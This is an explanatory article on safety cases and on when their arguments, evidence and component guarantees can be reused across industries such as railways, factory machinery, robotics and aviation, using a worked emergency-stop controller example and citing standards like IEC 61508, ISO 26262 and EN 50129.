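# When a safety case built in one domain can be reused for another

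## What is a safety case, and what can be reused from one?

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies that build or run nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft write safety cases, usually because a regulator or customer requires them, and independent assessors then look for faults in them. Writing one takes a lot of work. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reports that safety cases in the petrochemical industry often run to several hundred pages. Engineers therefore have good reason to reuse all or part of a successful argument for another machine or in another industry. Whether they can depends largely on which part they reuse.

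*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives concern outcomes, so a manufacturer that shows a brake meets a design standard must also explain why a brake of that standard makes the train safe enough. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument is valid. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that engineers should begin the safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until the system goes out of use.

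Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act 1959 and revised it in 1965. Feakins and colleagues date the first formal safety case requirement to that revision year. In offshore oil, an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The first of the Cullen Inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators should submit a safety case for every installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*), and regulations requiring this followed in 1992. Railways adopted safety cases in 1994, when privatisation was splitting the network among many companies. The Ministry of Defence made them an essential part of buying equipment in 1996 and later included military aircraft. In each of these industries, the regulator came to set goals and left the operator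 to show that it had met them. Since 2024, there has also been interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability.

### The parts of the argument

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "all identified hazards are adequately managed in the hazard log". A hazard is a potential source of harm. Evidence is the tests, analyses and records that support the claims. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the top claim, usually through several layers of smaller claims. Context is the information a reader needs to interpret a claim, such as which system and version it covers, where the system is used, and how "safe" is defined.

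A less visible part of a safety case is the warrant, the reason a piece of evidence or a sub-claim supports the claim above it. A brake test on a dry track supports a claim about stopping distance in service only if the rails in service offer about as much grip. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) summarize their method, Assurance 2.0, in which most steps of an argument have a "side-claim" next to the ordinary sub-claims. The side-claim is a natural place to write the warrant.

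A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step of the argument. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of a small drone whose makers claim that it can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. Even if a wind reading from the ground is accurate, the claim could be false, because the fault is in the step from the reading to the claim.

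Engineers often draw these structures as diagrams, in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, now maintains its definition. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a rectangle holds a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the line of reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it, and a circle holds a "solution", a reference to evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own symbols. A dashed arrow marks a challenge, and a cross marks whatever the challenge has defeated. Context attached to a goal applies to every goal that supports it. This rule matters a great deal for reuse, because changing the context at the top changes it for the whole branch.

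The consultancy Adelard developed the other notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes just three kinds of element, and authors may write context into the text of a claim. They may also omit the argument element where the intended audience already understands the reasoning. That is sensible among colleagues, but an engineer from another industry may not understand it. Neither notation makes an argument true, as SCSC states explicitly for GSN. Drawing on experience of a fatal military aircraft fire, Haddon-Cave (2017) warned in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that such a diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

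### Integrity levels

Some of the evidence in a safety case concerns how carefully people built the system, and most industries grade that care. An integrity level is the grade of rigour that a standard requires for a safety function, based on the risk. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, has four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs). According to an overview by its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), a SIL 1 function reduces risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and the range is ten times higher at each level, reaching 100,000 at SIL 4. For example, if an accident would otherwise happen once in 10 years, a SIL 1 function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 makes it once in 800 years. The levels exist largely because of systematic failures, such as software errors or forgotten requirements, which don't come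 from wear as random hardware failures do. The IEC cites a study of 34 control-system incidents, 44% of which were caused primarily by a faulty specification. A SIL applies to a single function, so a SIL 3 rating for a controller's stopping function doesn't cover anything else the controller does.

Other industries have their own scales. Civil aviation assigns Development Assurance Levels (DALs) from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for those with no effect on safety (Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues, 2012, *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels*). Cars have Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) from A to D, but D is the strictest, so A is the lowest ASIL and the highest DAL. Engineers cannot simply convert one scale into another. *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety*, a trade-association article, points to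 differences in how the car and machinery levels are derived and validated, and *A cross-domain comparison of software development assurance standards*, which covers six industries, offers only tentative equivalences.

### A worked example: an emergency stop for a train

The example is illustrative and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. It follows the steps SCSC recommends: state the top goal and its basis, choose a strategy and justify it, then divide the goal until evidence can support each piece directly.

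An underground railway wants to fit its trains with an emergency-stop controller. When the controller detects a fault in the doors, motors or brakes, it cuts traction (the power to the motors) and applies the brakes. The safety case's top claim is that the controller is acceptably safe for passenger trains on this line. The setting is a line entirely in tunnel, with a top speed of 20 metres per second (72 km/h), signals that keep at least 250 metres of clear track ahead of every train, and technicians who test each controller monthly. The safety case also assumes that a stationary train is safe, since signals hold back the train behind and staff can lead the passengers out, but this assumption would not carry over to an aircraft in flight.

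The strategy is to deal with each hazard in turn. This works only if the list of hazards is complete, so the railway also needs evidence that it is, such as a hazard analysis in which drivers and maintenance staff took part.

| Hazard | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The controller misses a fault or sends no command | It fails on at most one demand in 2,000 | Fault-tree analysis, tests with deliberate faults, development records for SIL 3 |
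| The train stops too late | It stops from top speed within 250 metres | Brake trials on dry and wet rails, timing of the traction cut |
| The train stops so sharply that standing passengers fall | Braking never exceeds 1.3 m/s² | Recordings from the brake trials |
| The train stops without cause | Passengers on a stationary train come to no serious harm | Analysis of the signalling, an evacuation drill |

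The figure of one in 2,000 comes from the required risk reduction. Suppose that without the controller such faults would lead to a fatal accident once in 5 years, and the regulator tolerates one in 10,000 years. The controller must then reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, which is within the SIL 3 band of 1,000 to 10,000.

The stopping distance includes the 20 metres the train covers during the one second the controller needs to act. In the worst of the trials, on wet rails, the train slowed at 0.9 m/s². The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 400 / 1.8, or about 222 metres. The total is 242 metres, with 8 metres to spare.

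A reviewer now raises the defeater that fallen leaves can make rails more slippery than water does. If leaves brought the deceleration down to 0.8 m/s², the train would need 270 metres to stop and the sub-claim would be false. The railway replies that no leaves fall in a tunnel. This answers the defeater, but the sub-claim now depends on the line being in a tunnel. An engineer who reuses the brake-trial report for a line in the open air will also reuse its 242-metre figure but may never learn that leaves could make the stopping distance longer.

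### What changes between domains

A domain is an industry or field of use with its own equipment, operating conditions, accepted level of risk and rules. In the train example, a new domain could bring different brakes, a different climate or different people, such as owners who never carry out the monthly test. It could also bring a different view of how much harm is tolerable. IEC defines tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, so the regulator's figure of one accident in 10,000 years reflects a society and its railways as much as the controller.

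Regulators also differ widely in what they accept as a demonstration of safety, even within one country. The British industries that Sujan and colleagues reviewed all accept the principle that operators must reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. But the nuclear regulator publishes detailed assessment principles, car makers have no such settled criteria, and civil aircraft certification does not require a safety case.

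These things can change independently. When the underground railway extends its line into the open air, the trains, staff and regulator stay the same, but the new environment makes leaves on the track a hazard again. The name of the industry is therefore a poor guide to whether a safety argument still holds.

### What can be carried over

Reusing a safety case can mean reusing the method, an argument pattern, a component safety case, a body of evidence, or the conclusion itself. Each kind of reuse relies on a different assumption about the new system and so needs a different justification.

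Reusing the method means writing down claims, arguments and evidence and having a sceptic challenge them. A railway that learns this from the nuclear industry doesn't need any facts about reactors, but it does have to show that the method improves its own decisions, which takes reviewers with enough skill and time. Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted safety cases because the idea seemed sensible, without empirical proof that it worked. The method's record in newer fields such as hospitals, cars and robots needs to be judged separately.

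An argument pattern is a reusable template for a safety argument, with blanks to fill in for each system. Kelly and McDermid's *Safety Case Patterns* describes one for arguing that a system is safe because each of its safety-related functions is safe. The user must first identify all those functions, then show either that they do not interact or that their interactions are harmless. Some patterns suit many industries, such as one for arguing that software meets its integrity level. Others are of little use elsewhere, such as one for compliance with a particular regulator's principles. To justify using a pattern, the user has to show that its stated conditions hold for the new system and supply new evidence for every blank. Gohar and colleagues propose keeping defeaters, or doubts about an argument, for reuse in a similar way, each with a note of the circumstances in which it applies. Reusing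 doubts is fairly low-risk, since an irrelevant one wastes some of a reviewer's time rather than hiding a hazard, as an irrelevant reassurance can.

A component safety case covers one part and is meant for use inside the safety case of a larger system. It states application conditions, which are the conditions of use under which its safety claim holds. For the train controller, these would include the top speed, the monthly test and the 250 metres of clear track. A second railway could rely on the component safety case if it met all of these conditions, but the railway itself would have to show that it did. There is a commercial reason to work this way. IEC describes a large market for generic elements, such as sensors, that conform to IEC 61508 and are used in systems covered by the standards of several industries.

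An engineer can also reuse evidence without the argument it supported. The brake-trial report remains a true account of the trials, but an engineer who cites it for a new train must show that the train uses the same version of the same brakes under a similar load, and that the trials covered the conditions in which the new train will run.

The conclusion, "this controller is acceptably safe", is the hardest part to reuse. It holds in the new domain only if every step supporting it holds there too and the new regulator tolerates at least as much harm as the old one did. Kelly and McDermid observed that engineers already reused arguments informally, by cutting and pasting text from one project's safety case into the next. The new context might differ from the old in ways that invalidated a critical assumption, and if an argument later proved faulty, it was hard to trace where else it had been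 pasted.

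## What makes an argument hold outside the setting it was written for?

An argument copied into a new safety case can read as well as it did in the old one and still be wrong, because the reasons it worked belonged to the old setting. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's distinction between data and warrants helps to find those reasons. *The Uses of Argument* (1958) starts from two questions a sceptic can ask about any claim. The answer to "What have you got to go on?" is a set of facts, which Toulmin called data. The answer to "How do you get there?" is the warrant, a general rule. In Toulmin's best-known example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the datum is that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects.

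A warrant needs support of its own, which Toulmin called backing. As Verheij recounts in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Toulmin compared three warrants with the same form but different backing. Zoological classification backs "a whale will be a mammal", nationality law backs "a Bermudan will be a Briton", and population statistics back "a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim". An Act of Parliament could make the warrant about Bermudans false without affecting the one about whales. Toulmin also allowed for exceptions, such as a Bermudan who has become an American, and for qualifiers such as "presumably", which show how strongly the data support the claim.

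Godden (2002), in *On Toulmin's Fields And Wittgenstein's Later Views On Logic*, describes what varies from one field of argument to another. Almost the only constant is the layout of data, warrant and claim, while the content of the data, warrants and backing depends on the field. Words such as "possible" have the same force in every field, but the criteria for using them differ. "Acceptably safe" works the same way. In every industry it means that the machine may go into service, but a nuclear inspector and a car maker would want quite different evidence before using the phrase.

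Safety engineers adopted much of Toulmin's scheme. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces all the notations for safety arguments back to him. In the underground train's safety case, the datum is the brake-trial report. The warrant is that rails in service grip at least as well as the wet rails in the trials, and its backing is that the line runs in a tunnel. On an open-air line, the datum and the layout of the argument stay the same, but the warrant loses its backing. Toulmin observed that people appeal to data explicitly and to warrants implicitly, so the part of an argument most likely to fail in a new setting is also the part its writers are least likely to have written down.

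Toulmin never settled what a field is. Godden finds two definitions in Toulmin's book, one based on the logical type of the data and conclusions and the other on the problem the argument addresses, and later scholars added more. An engineer therefore cannot look up whether railways and factories belong to the same field. Checking each warrant in the argument is more useful. The formula for braking distance rests on mechanics and works for any vehicle that slows at a steady rate, but a warrant that rests on a maintenance contract or a country's law needs new backing in each new place. Bermejo-Luque notes in *Toulmin's Model of Argument and the Question of Relativism* that Toulmin's distinction led to a relativist reading, but safety engineers need not adopt it. Leaves make rails slippery whatever the local standards of argument are, though those standards affect how much evidence about the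 leaves a reviewer will want.

### Argument patterns

In 1997, Kelly and McDermid at York made the first attempt to replace informal copying with something more careful. *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns* proposed documented argument patterns. Besides the problems of changed contexts and untraceable faults, Kelly and McDermid found that copying was a poor way to save effort. Engineers missed chances to reuse good arguments, and project managers could not count on reuse when planning. Teams argued the same point in slightly different ways for no good reason, and had nowhere to record what experienced people knew.

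A pattern includes a written description as well as the diagram with its blanks. The format comes from software design, which took it from the architect Christopher Alexander. The most important headings for reuse are intent, applicability and consequences. Intent describes what the pattern is meant to achieve. Applicability covers the circumstances in which an engineer may use the pattern and the information needed to do so. Consequences covers what the engineer must still prove after filling in the blanks. Denney and Pai (2015), in *Safety Case Patterns: Theory and Applications*, add that the description should make clear where engineers should not apply the pattern.

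Kelly and McDermid's fully documented example concerns the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The engineer first classifies every hazard in the hazard log as intolerable, tolerable or negligible. For an intolerable hazard, the engineer must show that the design has eliminated it or moved it into a lower class. For a tolerable hazard that remains, the argument needs three claims: that the system cannot provide some benefit without the hazard, that the designers have taken measures against it, and that the cost of any further measure would be disproportionate. For a negligible hazard, the engineer needs only an analysis showing that the risk is negligible.

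This pattern applies only where people accept ALARP as the way to weigh risks. The user also needs workable definitions of "intolerable", "tolerable", "negligible" and "disproportionate", typically from a regulator or a standard. One listed pitfall is a gap in these definitions, which leaves some hazards in no class and so drops them from the argument. In Toulmin's terms, a pattern supplies the layout and some notes on where the warrants hold, and the user has to find the backing.

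Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, fill in the blanks of a pattern for a train door controller. The blank for an unwanted event becomes "train departs with open doors", the blank for its cause becomes a broken position encoder combined with faulty infrared sensors, and the blank for a design change becomes more robust sensors. They also gave an early version of the pattern to 18 master's students, and 4 of the 6 groups could use it directly to build an argument from their own hazard analyses. Beginners can evidently follow a pattern, although the exercise did not test whether their arguments were right. Denney and Pai give each blank a type, so that software can ensure a blank meant for a requirement takes only a requirement, but the software cannot check whether it is the right requirement for the new machine.

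### Theories with conditions attached

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of SRI International want every step of an argument to be deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Many steps in real safety cases are inductive, so the sub-claims only make the claim likely. "The brakes, doors and motors are safe, so the train is safe" is an inductive step. It becomes deductive with the side-claim that the brakes, doors and motors, separately and in combination, are the only sources of danger. Anyone who reuses the step can check that written side-claim against the new machine, whereas an inductive step leaves the gap unstated.

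Hawkins, by contrast, describes safety arguments as mostly inductive, since nobody can prove claims about real systems with certainty. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that the premises are plausible rather than certain. Their method moves the doubt out of the step and into the side-claim, where a reviewer can see it. An engineer who can't yet make a step deductive may add a side-claim that something is missing and leave it unsupported as a reminder.

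Bloomfield and Rushby call reusable sub-arguments of this kind "theories". According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), any single topic with its own methods, knowledge, notations and documentation is a candidate for a theory, and industry committees might standardise some theories. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give examples from software, such as arguing that a program meets its specification or that an automated analysis of the code has ruled out certain errors. Specialists would develop and review each theory once, ideally certifying it in advance, and engineers would then apply it in many safety cases. In *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues compare this to defining a function in a computer program and calling it wherever it is needed.

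Each time engineers use a theory, they must show that its preconditions hold, supply the evidence it calls for, and match its terms to the objects and environment of the new system. They must also address each known defeater the theory lists, either by refuting it with evidence or by accepting it and justifying the remaining risk. For example, a theory of brake trials could include the side-claim that the trials covered the most slippery surface the vehicle will meet, and list fallen leaves as a defeater. Engineers on an open-air line would then have to address leaves before they could use the theory.

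Assurance 2.0 also separates a claim about "something measured", such as the braking distance in the trials, from a claim about "something useful", for example that trains on a particular line will stop in time. A theory has to connect the two, and that connection needs a new justification when the evidence is reused in another setting.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a way to judge how much old evidence is worth in its new role. In their example, engineers test a new version of a system and rely on a "test oracle", which is whatever they use to decide whether a test result is correct. The evidence that the oracle is sound is its good performance on the previous version. Let e be this evidence and c the claim that the oracle is sound for the new version. A measure due to the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim compares the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true with its probability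 if the claim is false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

If a sound oracle would have performed well with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.1, the measure is 0.8, which is strong support. But if the requirements have changed between versions, an oracle that misjudges the new requirements could have done just as well on the old ones. Both probabilities are then 0.9 and the measure is zero. These figures are only illustrative, and Bloomfield and Rushby prefer rough grades such as low, medium and high. It is still useful to ask whether any borrowed evidence would look different if the claim were false in the new setting.

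Varadarajan and colleagues favour a rule in which the doubt about a claim is the sum of the doubts about its sub-claims and side-claim. If three sub-claims and a side-claim each carry a doubt of 1%, the claim above them carries 4%. If a move to a new domain raises the doubt about the side-claim to 20% and leaves the sub-claims as well supported as before, the total becomes 23%, and a reviewer who checks only the sub-claims will miss most of it.

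### A test for reusing a component

Because of its application conditions, a component safety case supports a conditional claim: if assumptions A hold, the component guarantees G. Computer scientists have long used such claims to verify software in parts, under the name of assume-guarantee reasoning, and Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, proposed extending the method to certification. Let T stand for the conditions that the new system provides, and R for what the new system needs from the component. An engineer may reuse the component's safety case if all of the following are true:

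1. T implies A, so the new system meets every assumption.
2. G implies R, so the guarantee is at least as strong as the need.
3. The component brings no new hazard into the new system.

The new system provides T, which ensures A. The old safety case shows that A ensures G, and G in turn ensures R. The direction of each link matters. If the old case assumes a temperature between 0 and 40 degrees and the new equipment cabinet stays between 10 and 30, then T implies A. If the new cabinet can reach 45 degrees, T does not imply A, and the old case does not cover temperatures above 40. The component may still work at 45 degrees, but someone has to establish that separately.

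When engineers write the conditions precisely enough, software can check both implications. Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) gives a toy example that includes two components, each of which assumes an input below 20. The first guarantees an output of less than twice its input, and the second guarantees an output of less than its input plus 15. If an engineer feeds the first component's output into the second, an input below 10 keeps the first output below 20, so the second component's assumption holds and the final output stays below 35. An input of 15 still meets the first component's assumption, but the first output can then be almost 30, and the second component guarantees nothing for inputs of 20 or more.

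The method needs special care to avoid circular reasoning, because if two components each assume that the other works, both can fail without either breaking its guarantee. Certification must also cover failures. Rushby's slides on *Modular Certification* give the example of an aircraft's thrust reverser, which relies on sensor readings from the engine controller. A certifier needs to know what the reverser does both with and without those readings. Rushby therefore proposed separate assumptions and guarantees for normal and abnormal conditions. Sljivo (2018), in *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems*, adds that matching specifications do not show that a component behaves as specified. The new user also needs the supporting argument and evidence, in addition to anything else the industry's standards require for components.

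Studying the old safety case alone cannot show whether the component brings in a new hazard. Hazards arise from the combination of a machine, its surroundings and the people near it, and the old case lists the hazards of a different machine. The guarantee also covers only part of what the component does. The train controller gives off heat, draws current and occasionally stops the train unnecessarily. Its makers had little reason to guarantee anything about behaviour that was harmless on a train.

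Rushby points out in *Composition of Critical Properties* that a single component can easily make an aeroplane unsafe but cannot make it safe on its own. This is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and approves other components only as part of an aeroplane or engine. Rushby's *Emergent Misbehavior* illustrates the problem with three components. Engineers verify that components 1 and 2 together have one desired property and that components 1 and 3 together have another. When all three run together, component 3 disturbs the interaction between the other two, which lose their verified property even though every component is working correctly.

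If R were complete, it would already rule out new hazards, and the separate condition about them would be redundant. In practice, R is a list that people draw up from the hazards they have thought of, often before they know what else the component does. The separate condition requires somebody to examine the new machine with the component in it.

### The emergency stop on three other machines

The railway's 242-metre stopping distance depended on its trains and rails, so that figure cannot be reused when the emergency-stop controller moves to another kind of machine. A narrower guarantee might still be reusable, namely that the controller cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes within one second of a fault, failing to do so on at most one demand in 2,000. The assumptions are that technicians test the controller monthly and connect it to suitable sensors, motors and brakes. Suppose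 every new owner meets these assumptions, so T implies A throughout. The figures below are again illustrative.

Stopping is usually the right response for a factory arm. The arm works inside a fence, and the controller must stop it when someone opens the gate. If the gate is 2.4 metres from the nearest point the arm can reach, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second gets to that point in 1.5 seconds. The controller takes 1 second and the brakes take another 0.3, so the arm stops 0.2 seconds before the person arrives. If the gate is only 1.6 metres away, the person arrives after 1 second, while the arm is still moving, even though the controller has worked as guaranteed.

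How often the controller has to act is a bigger problem. On the train, it had to act about once in 5 years, so one failure in 2,000 demands meant one failure in 10,000 years. Factory workers who open the gate 10 times a day, 250 days a year, make 2,500 demands a year, so the same guarantee allows 1.25 failures a year.

The arm also has hazards that the train did not. A gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop its load when the controller acts, and locked brakes can hold a trapped worker in place. Engineers can deal with both, for example with a spring-closed gripper and a manual brake release, but they have to identify these hazards themselves because a train's safety case does not cover them.

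A two-legged walking robot keeps its balance by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls when the controller cuts the power. Suppose its engineers adopt a common machine requirement and define R as "all motors stop within one second of a fault". G implies R and T implies A, but the robot still falls and can hit someone standing next to it. If it weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from nearly 10 metres. Locking the joints does not help much, because a rigid robot can topple too. Crouching before cutting the power would be safer, but it requires working motors, and a faulty motor may be the reason for the stop. The designers need different responses to different faults, and the evidence from the train covers only the power cut.

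An aircraft in flight has no safe way to stop. Cutting engine power creates an emergency, and after most faults the crew needs enough thrust and control to reach a runway, so R is close to the opposite of G. Early in the take-off run the crew can stop safely, but beyond a certain speed too little runway remains. Whether stopping is safe can therefore depend on when it happens as well as on the type of machine.

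The old safety case is also missing the rate at which the controller stops by mistake, which is one of the most important figures for an aircraft. The railway never needed this figure because a needless stop only delays a train, so the designers may even have made the controller oversensitive on purpose.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The railway's safety case included the assumption that a stationary train is safe. Railway engineers could easily have left it out as too obvious, and every formal check would still have passed. A formal check only compares written statements, so it cannot find one that nobody wrote. The computer scientist Cliff Jones, whom Bloomfield and Rushby quote, made a similar point about programs: mathematics can show that a program satisfies its specification, but not that the specification does something useful. Software carried over from the Ariane 4 rocket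 to the Ariane 5 is a well-known example of an old assumption that no longer held. Engineers cannot list in advance every fact that might matter, a difficulty for which Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, uses Anthony Hall's term "unbounded relevance".

Engineers can search systematically for what could go wrong in the new setting. In a fault-tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event and work back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they start from the failure of each part and work forward to its effects. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through the design with guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" and imagines what each would mean at each point. Applying "no power" to a standing robot quickly leads the team to see that it would fall. These methods depend on what the people in the room can imagine,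 so some of them need to know the new machine well. Experts on the old component may be the least likely to notice their own long-held assumptions about it.

Engineers can also calculate some assumptions. Rushby's *Composing Safe Systems* describes assumption synthesis, in which engineers work out the weakest assumptions about its environment under which a component can still deliver its guarantee. For a component with a precise model of its states, a learning algorithm can do this automatically. Engineers revise the design if the resulting assumptions are implausible, and otherwise record them as conditions for future users. This can reveal a dependence that the designers never noticed, but it covers only the stated guarantee and the quantities in the model. For example, a model of the emergency-stop controller that includes power and brakes but not gravity will never produce the assumption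 that the machine stays upright without power.

Other methods have people challenge the argument. In Hawkins's method, each time engineers divide a claim into smaller ones, they look for ways the new piece of argument could be wrong, now or in the future, before they continue. Challenges at this stage can still change the design, whereas people who write a safety case after development are under pressure to show that the finished system is safe. In Hawkins's example of an insulin pump, the top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the writers must define each term. They define routine use as following the user's guide to treat a listed set of conditions. A clinic that wants to treat other conditions can then see that the argument does not cover that use.

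Bloomfield and Rushby suggest going as far as writing a "countercase", a complete argument for the opposite of the top claim. This is a good exercise for a reused component because whoever writes the countercase has to look for harm even when everything works as specified. For the walking robot, a countercase could begin by observing that the controller is most dangerous when it works correctly.

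Engineers can also remove some interactions instead of trying to foresee them. On a partitioned computer, a faulty program cannot overwrite another program's memory, take up its processor time or block its access to a shared data link. Rushby stresses that this protection comes from the architecture, not the components, so anyone who moves a component has to check the new host. Partitioning does not prevent interactions through the controlled machine, which Rushby lists in *Compositional Assurance* among the interfaces that engineers may overlook. For example, the robot would still fall over when its motors lost power, even if partitioning kept the emergency-stop software from interfering with the balancing software.

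## How does a component's safety case carry over into another system?

Standards for industrial equipment, cars, railways and aircraft have rules for reusing a component together with its safety evidence. The rules differ in how much the developer needs to know about the eventual use and how much the integrator, who builds the component into a larger system, gets to see. All of them still require someone to argue that the complete system is safe.

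### Routes in the standards

In IEC 61508, the general standard for programmable safety systems, the reusable part is called a "compliant item" and can be hardware or software. Ruiz López explains in *A Harmonized Compositional Assurance Approach for Safety-Critical Systems* that the developer must supply a safety manual describing the item's functions and interfaces, and that integrators need this manual before they can start. A manual for a pressure sensor, for instance, might give the highest permitted temperature and the recalibration interval.

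Car suppliers often design a part before they know which cars will use it. ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, allows for this with the Safety Element out of Context (SEooC). The supplier follows the standard from the start but, without the requirements a car maker would normally provide, has to make assumptions about the rest of the car and the safety requirements its designers will place on the part. One of Ruiz López's examples is an electronic parking lock, which holds the transmission when the driver selects parking mode. Its supplier might assume that the car provides a reliable speed signal, so that the lock never engages while the car is moving. A car maker that buys the lock has to check each assumption, and if one is false, either the car or the lock has to change.

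ISO 26262 has a different route for existing parts that were not developed under it, such as off-the-shelf software. Engineers can "qualify" such software for reuse if its function stays identical. Under the standard, a good service record also counts as evidence if the conditions of use match.

For railway signalling, the European standard EN 50129 divides the safety case into three layers. *Railway applications* (2007), a guide from CENELEC, the European electrical standards committee, defines a generic product as one that performs certain functions under stated conditions, a generic application as a system for a category of uses, and a specific application as a system for one installation. For example, a device that counts passing axles could be a generic product, a level-crossing system that uses it a generic application, and the crossing on a named road a specific application. The developer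 argues once that the axle counter works, and the safety case for each new crossing can refer to that argument.

However, every system still needs a safety case for its specific application. Under the Irish rail regulator's guidance, CRR's *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*, applicants can refer to generic safety cases to avoid repeating work, but only a safety case for the specific application can support permission to enter service. The regulator also asks applicants to state the constraints, dependencies, assumptions and caveats in every chapter. BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), the British publication of the new edition of EN 50129, keeps both generic and specific safety cases and has a clause on the dependencies between them. The main technical changes concern cybersecurity, software tools and testing. The previous edition remains valid alongside the new one until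 31 May 2029 at the latest.

In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves many kinds of equipment under Technical Standard Orders, which set minimum standards for a given function. An operating system has no aircraft function of its own, so it could not be approved this way, as a Honeywell certification manager complained in Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005). Integrators instead negotiated each project separately with local FAA offices. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), an advisory circular still in force, describes one acceptable way, but not the only one, to get software accepted for reuse.

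Under this circular, the developer plans for reuse from the beginning and tells integrators what they must do to gain full credit for the earlier work and which verification activities they must repeat on their own system. If the code and its supporting records stay unchanged, the integrator can take credit for the developer's work without necessarily seeing it. This suits suppliers who want to keep their source code secret. Uptake was slow at first. In October 2009, nearly five years after the circular appeared, the aviation chart maker Jeppesen announced that its acceptance letter was only the second the FAA had issued (Jeppesen, 2009).

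DO-297 gives guidance on integrated modular avionics, in which several aircraft programs share one computer instead of each having its own. It lets engineers seek acceptance in stages: for the computing platform, for each program, for the combination, and finally for the combination installed in the aircraft. The platform's supplier defines a "usage domain", a set of rules and limits within which other engineers can configure the platform without losing the acceptance already granted for it. If the platform keeps the programs properly separated, engineers can change one program without reopening the whole safety case. FAA (2010) guidance on modular avionics covers the reuse of software, hardware and environmental test data under separate headings, which is sensible because a change of aircraft can invalidate the vibration tests without affecting the code.

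Under these routes, an accepted component still needs many checks after engineers integrate it into a new system. Across the guidance examined, Ruiz López counted 36 properties to verify for a reused part in an aircraft, 30 in a car and 24 in a medical device. The counts don't measure how long each check takes.

### One integration, step by step

Suppose an open-air commuter line wants to buy the underground trains' emergency-stop controller from its supplier. The figures are again illustrative. The order of work follows *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering*, in which Conmy and Bate describe how to join a component's argument to the argument for a whole system.

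The supplier does not know its future customers, so it starts from an assumed requirement that the controller cut traction and command the brakes within 1 second of a fault, failing on at most 5 demands in 10,000. It then argues that the controller meets this requirement and lists the application conditions. Conmy and Bate want the argument to cover the quality of the evidence too, including how old it is, who produced it and which version of the component it concerns. In one of their examples, tests give 95% confidence that a program always finishes within 3 milliseconds. An integrator also needs to know which processor the tests used, because the result would not apply to a slower one.

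The commuter line does its own hazard analysis before it looks at what the controller offers. It finds that the trains need a brake command within 1.2 seconds and that it can tolerate 10 failures in 10,000 demands. The supplier's guarantee is stricter than both requirements, so it meets them. The line's engineers then compare the supplier's conditions and wording with the real trains and find four mismatches.

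| Supplier's safety case | Commuter line | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's cabinet stays between 0 and 40 °C | It reaches 48 °C in summer | Ventilate the cabinet, or test the controller at higher temperatures |
| Technicians test the controller monthly | They plan to test it every three months | Change the maintenance plan |
| The brakes apply when their control line loses power | The brakes apply when their control line receives power | Change the brakes, or add a relay that reverses the signal |
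| The controller "opens the traction contactor" | The safety requirement is to "remove power from every motor" | Show from the wiring that one contactor supplies every motor |

The last mismatch is only a difference in wording, and the engineers can resolve it in the argument. Conmy and Bate call the piece of argument that joins two such claims a safety argument contract. The contract has to give the reason one claim supports the other, which in this case is the wiring diagram. Ruiz López reports that an avionics industry group first tried recording these links in simple tables, but the tables had no room for the reasoning. The group also warned that components developed separately rarely share a context, and that the differences are greater when the components come from different domains.

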